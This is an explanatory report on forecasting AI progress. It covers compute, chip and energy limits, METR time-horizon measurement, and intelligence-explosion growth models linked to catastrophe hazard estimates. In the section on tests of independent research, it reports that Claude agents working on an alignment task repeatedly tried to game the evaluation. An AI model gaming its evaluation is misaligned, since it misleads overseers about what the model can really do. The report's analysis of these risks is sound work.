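Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks electricity in the United States will not be a problem. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. This is compatible with the calculation above, because AI will never need 800 gigawatts if factories can't produce enough chips.

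### Chip factories

ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Neither company can expand production as quickly as demand can grow.

Memory chips are already scarce. Micron, one of the main manufacturers, expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and 2028 and its customers to pay more than in 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. AI agents are one cause, because they process long texts that have to stay in memory. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, more than 85% of the tokens agents process are text the model has already seen and has to keep in memory. A memory shortage would therefore limit the capacity to run agents more than it would limit peak arithmetic speed, although the capacity to run agents has recently been growing faster than peak speed.

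Shortages also raise prices, so part of any increase in spending would go to higher prices instead of more computation. A war or a major earthquake in Taiwan could cut the supply of new chips much more suddenly. Existing chips would keep running, so total installed computing power would stop growing but not collapse.

### Smaller transistors and more researchers

If spending can only grow with the economy, computing power can only keep growing fast if chips improve. Transistors can't shrink forever, because they are made of atoms and because current leaks through barriers only a few atoms thick. Kurzweil accepted this and repeated Intel's expectation that transistor features would be a few atoms wide by 2022. Manufacturers have continued to fit more transistors onto each piece of silicon since then, but the number is rising more slowly than it used to.

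Moore's law held for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, Moore's law might have slowed long before chips reached any physical limit.

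Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. If the 18-fold increase in research effort was spread evenly over those doublings, each took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, each further doubling would then take 14% longer than the last. Ten more doublings would take roughly 40 years instead of 20 if the first took two years. AI that does research could shorten this time by adding to the workforce.

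Better designs, faster memory and cheaper manufacturing can raise computation per dollar even if transistors stop shrinking. But if performance per dollar stopped improving, sales of computing power could grow only as fast as spending. If spending grew 2% a year, sales would double every 35 years.

### The ultimate limits

Physics also limits how much computation a unit of energy can provide. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation uses roughly 250 million times that minimum. If one operation has to erase about 1,000 bits, efficiency could improve about 250,000-fold. At the present doubling time of 2.4 years, chips would reach that limit in about 43 years. Designs that avoid erasing information could in principle go further.

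Energy supply is a nearer limit. If AI's electricity use kept doubling every year, in about 23 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Other calculations give limits for any possible technology. Lloyd finds that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Reaching that limit from 10^15 operations a second would take nearly 120 doublings, or about 240 years if each doubling takes two years.

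Krauss and Starkman extend the calculation to the whole accessible universe. The universe's expansion is accelerating, which moves distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The same expansion produces a faint background warmth, and cooling a computer below that temperature takes extra energy. Dividing the available energy by the minimum needed to process one bit at that temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the entire future.

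"Universal Limits on Computation" (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) concludes that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. That is 400 doublings of 18 months each, or growth by a factor of about 10^120, so the figure effectively starts from a single bit. The world's AI chips can already process roughly 10^31 bits a year, which leaves about 300 doublings. Those would take some 440 years at 18 months each, or about 220 years at nine months each.

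## Are the abilities of AI systems growing exponentially?

Computing power matters to forecasts of catastrophe mainly because it can make AI systems more capable. Analysts can count chips and measure their speed, but ability has no natural unit. One widely used measure, the time horizon, has been doubling every few months, but whether ability itself is growing exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

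### Choosing a scale

We can only say that AI ability doubles, or even rises steadily, if we have a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI, unlike for temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

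Results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, show how much the choice of measure matters. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the Tier 4 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. Progress measured in percentages has to level off, because no score can exceed 100%, but when the same scores are converted to the odds of solving a problem, they show a rise of about 770-fold, from 19 to 1 against to about 41 to 1 in favour.

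*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into a single index. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that a gain of about five points on this index corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By this rule, if a model family's score rises steadily by five points every four months, its time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every four months.

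OpenAI has proposed a third scale, perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. Yet the time horizon rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. Perplexity doesn't reflect this gain because it leaves out everything a model learns after the initial training.

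The time horizon is useful for forecasting because hours of skilled work mean something outside the test and allow comparisons over many years. Most benchmarks become useless once models solve nearly every problem, and scores on their harder replacements can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this by ranking tasks from several benchmarks by how long they take a person. The shortest take a second and the longest take hours, so GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, fits on the same chart as models that write complex programs.

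### How METR measures it

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempt each task. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

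Each model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, a is higher for more capable models, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the time horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so log2(t) = a/b.

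For example, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026, and it could do tasks of about 4 hours with 80% success. These two figures imply that b is about 0.69, which makes the odds of success equal to the time horizon divided by the length of the task. The model would therefore have odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance, of completing a one-hour task, and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task.

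A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

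### How fast the time horizon is growing

The table combines the estimates in a January 2026 update by METR (2026) with more recent ones.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
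| Best public models tested | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on harder tasks |

The doubling time was about seven months for the whole period from 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. But the doubling time hasn't become steadily shorter in the estimates since 2024, so the growth looks more like a change from one exponential to a faster one than like a hyperbola.

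The last two rows of the table don't reliably indicate a slowdown, although growth from 12 to 27 hours in nine months is a doubling time of nearly eight months. METR changed the tasks between the two estimates, and the earlier estimate had a very wide margin of error. Changing the tasks can alter the trend by itself. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

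The human completion times are another source of error, because 29% of the tasks in the January set had no valid timings and METR used expert estimates instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about these times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every time horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for example if METR had timed better programmers on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

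The same proportional increase in the time horizon may also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated progress in 2023 and 2024. It can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the leading time horizon was already an hour.

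### Extrapolating from 27 hours

Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2. The dates below count from November 2026.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months (September 2027) | 22 months (autumn 2028) |
| 7 months | 18 months (June 2028) | 44 months (July 2030) |
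| 9 months | 24 months (November 2028) | 56 months (July 2031) |

If the 27-hour figure is off by a factor of 2.3, the first row shifts by only about four months, so the forecast depends mostly on what is driving the trend and whether it will last.

### What drives the trend

Bigger computers explain only part of the growth in AI abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, training methods or data. Ho and colleagues estimated that this progress makes training about six times as efficient each year, so a result that needs 600 chips this year would need about 100 next year.

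Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. About 10,000 H100 chips, a tiny fraction of the world's stock, could perform 10^26 operations in four months at full speed. A shortage of new chips would therefore not immediately prevent training runs of this size.

Much of the recent progress has come from training models further after their initial training. In one such method, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, attributes the faster growth since 2024 to companies expanding this kind of training, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A company can raise reinforcement learning from 1% of its computing budget to 50% only once. After that, reinforcement learning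 can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

The pace had not slowed by November 2026. One reason may be that OpenAI's initial training, judging by its perplexity figures, started to improve again with GPT-5.3. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks much of the recent advance comes from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work. If so, some of the trend could continue without larger models, though gains from tools can also shrink after a large initial improvement.

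A rough calculation can estimate the effect of slower growth in computing power. Suppose the computing power used for training grows as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, and the time horizon depends on computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. That product grows 15-fold a year, and algorithms account for about two-thirds of its doublings.

| Growth in computing power | Gain in efficiency | Time horizon doubles every | Working year reached in |
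|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 4.4 months | 28 months |
| none | 6-fold a year | 5.4 months | 34 months |
| none | 2.45-fold a year | 10.9 months | 68 months |

The second row shows roughly what would happen if spending on chips stopped rising but the chips kept improving. In the third row, a complete stop in computing growth delays the working year by only one year. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The last row assumes that efficiency would double only half as often without more computing power.

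METR used internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following twelve months. But METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

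### Half-success and reliability

Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. The next table applies the curve from the Mythos example to a model with a 27-hour time horizon. The last column assumes that the time horizon at every success rate doubles every 3.6 months.

| Required success rate | Longest task now | Wait until it reaches 27 hours |
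|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | none |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 7 months |
| 95% | 85 minutes | 15 months |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1.6 minutes | 36 months |

If these assumptions hold, requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast by a fixed period, which is two years for 99% success. METR expects similar trends at higher success rates because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar. It has not measured the trend at 99%, which would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

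Data from real work suggest that reliability may be improving more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses through the middle of each range gives a task length for 50% success of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the task length for 80% success rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

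Two points are too few to determine a curve precisely, but Naam, who uses more of the data and allows for faulty requests, also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and gets nine minutes for Google. Estimates that convert benchmark scores into time horizons are 33 and 41 times higher. At the current pace, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress. Naam argues that the gap is also growing. That would be a bigger problem for the forecasts, because the delay would keep getting longer.

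Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the project might do the same task much faster. Real requests can also be unclear or impossible, which limits the success rate however capable the model is. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

### Work that is hard to score

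Most of METR's tasks have an answer that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the benchmark may favour the abilities that companies find easiest to train. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences from real work that METR has acknowledged. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalise a single mistake. Witkin concludes that one can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace workers or become dangerous.

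METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but time horizons differ greatly between fields. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but two verbal grades can't show whether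 the improvement is exponential.

METR has also tried measuring ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. In a contest to train a small language model faster, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress. This measure counts partial success and includes the cost of experiments, but METR has tried it on only one project, so there is no trend yet.

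### Running out of hard tasks

The time horizon avoids the ceiling of an ordinary test only while METR has tasks that the best models fail. Once a model solves nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and small changes in the results change the estimate a lot. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

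The harder tasks METR introduced in November solve the problem for now, but measurement becomes more expensive each time the length of tasks models can complete doubles. Timing four people on one month-long task takes 668 hours of skilled work, and a year-long task takes 8,000. If the trend continues, models will reach month-long tasks by September 2027, so METR may lose the ability to measure the trend before anyone knows whether it has slowed.

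### From task length to danger

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not be a measure of danger. A forecast of catastrophe would also need to estimate how often someone uses AI to attempt something catastrophic, or how often an AI attempts it without being asked. It would need the chance that an attempt succeeds against whatever defences exist, and the chance that a success harms the whole world:

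yearly hazard ≈ attempts per year × chance of success × chance that success is catastrophic

The formula works as long as the result is small. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten attempts a year, each requiring 2,000 hours of skilled work, and that 1% of successes would be catastrophic. If the curve from the Mythos example still held for such long projects, a model with a 27-hour time horizon would succeed 1.3% of the time, and the yearly hazard would be 0.13%. With a 2,000-hour time horizon, the chance of success would be 50% and the yearly hazard 5%.

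The danger in this example starts long before the time horizon reaches the length of the project, because even a small chance of success matters when success would do so much harm and many people can try. At first, each doubling of the time horizon nearly doubles the hazard. Later the effect shrinks. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 hours raises the hazard only from 5% to 6.7%. After that, any large increase must come from more attempts or more destructive ones.

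Real projects could be much harder than the curve implies. Growing a pathogen requires materials and laboratory skills that METR's software tasks don't test, and a failed attempt may alert the police. Trying again may not help much either, because the model may fail at the same step every time.

The time horizon can also understate danger. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many copies of a model can work on them at once. Searching thousands of programs for security flaws is this kind of work, so an attacker could do widespread damage even with an AI that has a short time horizon.

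## Could AI that does AI research make growth faster than exponential?

If AI systems can do AI research, better systems can do more of it, which leads to still better systems. Each improvement could then arrive sooner than the last, even if the number of human researchers stayed the same. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

### From Good to Davidson

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The argument alone doesn't establish this, because even a brilliant designer will slow down if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

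Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applies the same idea to the whole economy and asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its present rate, at some point before 2100. Davidson thinks the old loop between population and ideas broke in the richest countries in about 1880, several decades before world population growth peaked, because families had fewer children as incomes rose. Since about 1900, income per person in those countries has grown at a steady 2% a year.

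AI could restore the feedback loop, because higher output can pay for more AI systems even if it no longer leads to more children. Growth can also accelerate in standard growth models if machines can do workers' jobs. Otherwise, each extra machine adds less to output than the last, because there are too few workers to run them all.

Experts on long-run growth did not expect it to become explosive. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates only from 1900 onwards and did not mention AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also highly plausible. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income growth has only stayed constant, so income growth could fall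 if slower population growth means that the number of researchers grows more slowly.

### When does the loop accelerate?

An explosion in AI software would not have to wait for the rest of the economy. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI able to do all the work of AI researchers could start one even without additional chips. A simple model shows the condition:

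growth rate of software = c × E^a × S^(−b)

S is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by only about 52%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each doubling of the software cuts the pace by 29% unless effort increases.

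Once AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, software that is twice as good provides twice the research effort. E is then proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(a − b). The growth rate rises over time only if a/b is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times performance doubles when the total research effort doubles.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the returns are 1.2 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. The series 1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + … adds up to about 15, so the formal singularity comes after about 15 times the first doubling time. With b = 0.8, the returns are 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The table gives the waits in multiples of the first doubling time.

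| Improvement in software | Returns of 1.2 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Million-fold | 11 | 20 | 101 |
| Billion-fold | 13 | 30 | 424 |
| Infinite | 15 | never | never |

If the first doubling took 4.6 months, which matches the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency estimated by Ho and colleagues, the singularity date would be almost six years after AI took over the research. Growth would have to slow before then, because any program can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips.

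Returns below 1 can still make growth much faster if the number of chips keeps rising. Research effort is then proportional to chips multiplied by software, and with returns r, software eventually grows at a steady rate:

growth rate of software = r / (1 − r) × growth rate of chips

Without the feedback, the rate would be r times the growth rate of chips, so the feedback multiplies the rate by 1 / (1 − r). If returns (r) are 0.75, growth is four times as fast. It is still exponential, but the doubling time is a quarter as long.

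### Estimates of the returns

Estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1. In work for Epoch AI, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated them at about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimate a 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

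Both papers draw heavily on Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Stockfish and image classifiers are also narrow programs, and the returns could be different for general AI systems. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the data and assumptions throughout the debate are shakier than most people realize, and they recommend experiments to get better evidence.

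Naam's estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is much lower. Naam calculates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that strength corresponds to the returns in the model, they are now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback speeds up growth by only 11 to 25%. Part of the disagreement may arise because people still do much of the research, which weakens the loop, while Eth and Davidson ask what happens after full automation. But Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would cause runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

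### Do experiments need more chips?

AI research takes a lot of computing power because researchers learn by training and testing models. A company with a million automated researchers might have no chips left to test their ideas. In the past, the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so the returns estimated above may come from both, not from researchers alone.

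To include experiments in the model, let research effort be

E = L^0.4 × X^0.6

where L is research labour and X is the number of useful experiments. A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives a rough basis for these exponents. Asked what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, they gave median answers of 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, as OpenAI reported in November 2026. If those losses are equally bad, computing power has an exponent about 1.4 times as large as that of labour. The questions were hypothetical and separate, so the exponents could easily be wrong.

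If AI labour grows in proportion to the software but the number of experiments is fixed, then with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 the returns fall from 1.2 to 0.48. Software growth then slows instead of accelerating, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, rather than 7% less time.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computation experiments need. If an experiment needs half the computation each time the software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the returns go back to 1.2. In this example, growth accelerates as long as the number of possible experiments grows at least 72% as fast as the software.

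Whether that happens depends on the size of the experiments. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If a company's tests each use a tenth of the computing power of its largest training run, better algorithms make the test models more capable but don't let the company run more tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that this distinction changes the answer. They used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. The estimate was quite easily when they counted all experiments alike, but hardly at all when they counted only experiments near the size of the leading models. Data from four companies is too little to show which version is right.

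Training a new model may also take months, and the model can't contribute to research until it is trained. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally capable model in two months instead of four, or a better one in the original four. If the company splits the gains equally between shorter training and better models, efficiency has to double twice to halve the training time. Training time slows the loop but doesn't set a fixed minimum on the time between models.

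### Has AI already sped up AI research?

The best evidence that AI progress has sped up is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results shows a 1.9-fold speed-up. At about twice the earlier pace, Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in one, as Scripps News also reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

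METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. But the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the comparison could exaggerate the speed-up.

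Estimates from Anthropic's staff are much less reliable. In informal polls, some staff estimated that their own speed had increased as much as twelvefold. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. One person's faster coding doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

At OpenAI, progress looks closer to the existing trend. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Epoch AI's own figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year. By the rule that five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, the doubling time has fallen from 4.3 months to 3.7.

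Neither company's figures show that the returns to research are above 1, because the pace can currently rise just from AI taking over a larger share of the work. That source of acceleration ends when AI does all of it. After that, whether growth keeps speeding up depends on the returns.

AI is still well short of that point. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from March, but part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. They were less successful at launching training runs (35%). For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers credited people with all the central ideas. Some who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló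 que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

According to Naam, Anthropic's records show a similar division of labour. Anthropic's models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on their own.

### Tests of independent research

AI agents can do excellent research when a program can score the result. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to let a weak AI model train a stronger one. Two human researchers scored 0.23 in seven days, on a scale where 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. But Anthropic found no significant benefit when it applied the best method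 to one of its production models. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

On other kinds of problem, the best method scored 0.94 for checking mathematics but only 0.47 for reviewing code, according to The Decoder. Anthropic acknowledges that the original problem suited automation unusually well because it had a single, objective measure of success.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions with no such measure. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper and had six days, $3,000 and extra computing power to write its own paper. The original researchers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

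The agents read the literature, set up the hardware and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They had trouble deciding which ideas deserved a week of computing time and recognizing dead ends. Both agents spent less than half their money, and one stopped seven hours before the deadline. Since they didn't use all the computing power they had, more of it would not have solved these problems.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers were judging attempts at their own research questions. The main agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with better models. Still, the failures support the argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that benchmarks with easily checked answers cover only a narrow part of AI research. An estimate of the returns based on those benchmarks could be too high for the rest of the field.

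### Thorstad's and Walsh's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time to produce machines far more intelligent than people, and that several obstacles make this unlikely.

One obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find. Sustaining Moore's law, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But in the model this only means that b is greater than zero. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so the returns were about 5, far above 1. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply returns of about 0.3. An explosion is therefore still possible in some fields even if ideas get harder to find, but the estimates for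 AI software are too uncertain to show whether its returns are above or below 1.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because progress usually needs several things at once and the slowest one ends up limiting the rest. If AI speeds up a share f of the research work by a factor of s, and the other steps can't run at the same time, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Even if AI did half the work instantly, research would be only twice as fast. Automating 80% would make it at most five times as fast, and automating 95% at most twenty times. OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up more of researchers' time, which could slow progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

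METR's finding that nothing seemed likely to hold Anthropic back covers only twelve months, and METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Knowing what share of the work AI can do would help with a longer forecast. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. Repeating those ratings would show which tasks are holding the rest back.

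Physical limits are a weaker objection on the timescale of a catastrophe forecast. They guarantee that explosive growth will end, but it could do a great deal of damage first. If software could improve only a thousandfold, the curve with returns of 1.2 would still cover most of that improvement before it slowed.

Thorstad's final objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points. Suppose ability rises by one point whenever the software doubles. With returns of 1.2, the first 10 points take 7.5 times as long as the initial doubling, the next 10 take 3.7 times as long and the 10 after that take 1.9 times as long. Ability still accelerates, but far less than software does.

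AI researcher Toby Walsh gives further reasons for doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He expects AI to surpass people eventually, but not through runaway self-improvement. One of his arguments is that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, because running hundreds of experiments didn't give their agents good judgment. But newer AI systems also succeed at tasks that older ones failed, so they have improved in more than speed.

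Walsh also argues that human intelligence isn't a special tipping point, and that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability. Both points weaken Good's argument, which infers skill at machine design directly from general intelligence. They weaken the modern version of the argument less, because researchers can now directly measure how much AI contributes to AI research. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has sped up its own development while still being worse than people at choosing what to investigate.

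Walsh also argues from diminishing returns. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, even infinitely many will only double the system's original intelligence. The arithmetic is correct, but the halving is an assumption. In the model above, growth slows whenever the returns are below 1, but it never reaches such a ceiling.

Finally, Walsh points out that some problems get exponentially harder as they get larger, so even exponential improvement in computers barely helps. This limits what any AI can do in the worst case, but an AI doesn't have to solve every hard problem to be dangerous, or to be useful to mathematicians. No general method can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Yet Naam mentions that OpenAI has reported an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid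 flow.

### What the loop does to a catastrophe date

The effect on timing depends on the returns and on how much research speeds up when AI takes over. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of this initial speedup is eightfold. Times in the next table are in months from full automation, and assume that the relevant ability had been doubling every 3.6 months until then. In the last column, the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and doubles whenever ability doubles, as in the earlier examples of growing risk.

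| Scenario | 1,000-fold rise | Million-fold rise | 50% cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing trend continues | 36 months | 72 months | 38 months |
| Returns of 1.2, no jump | 27 months | 40 months | 30 months |
| Returns of 0.75, eightfold jump | 9 months | 39 months | 12 months |
| Returns of 1.2, eightfold jump | 3 months | 5 months | 4 months |

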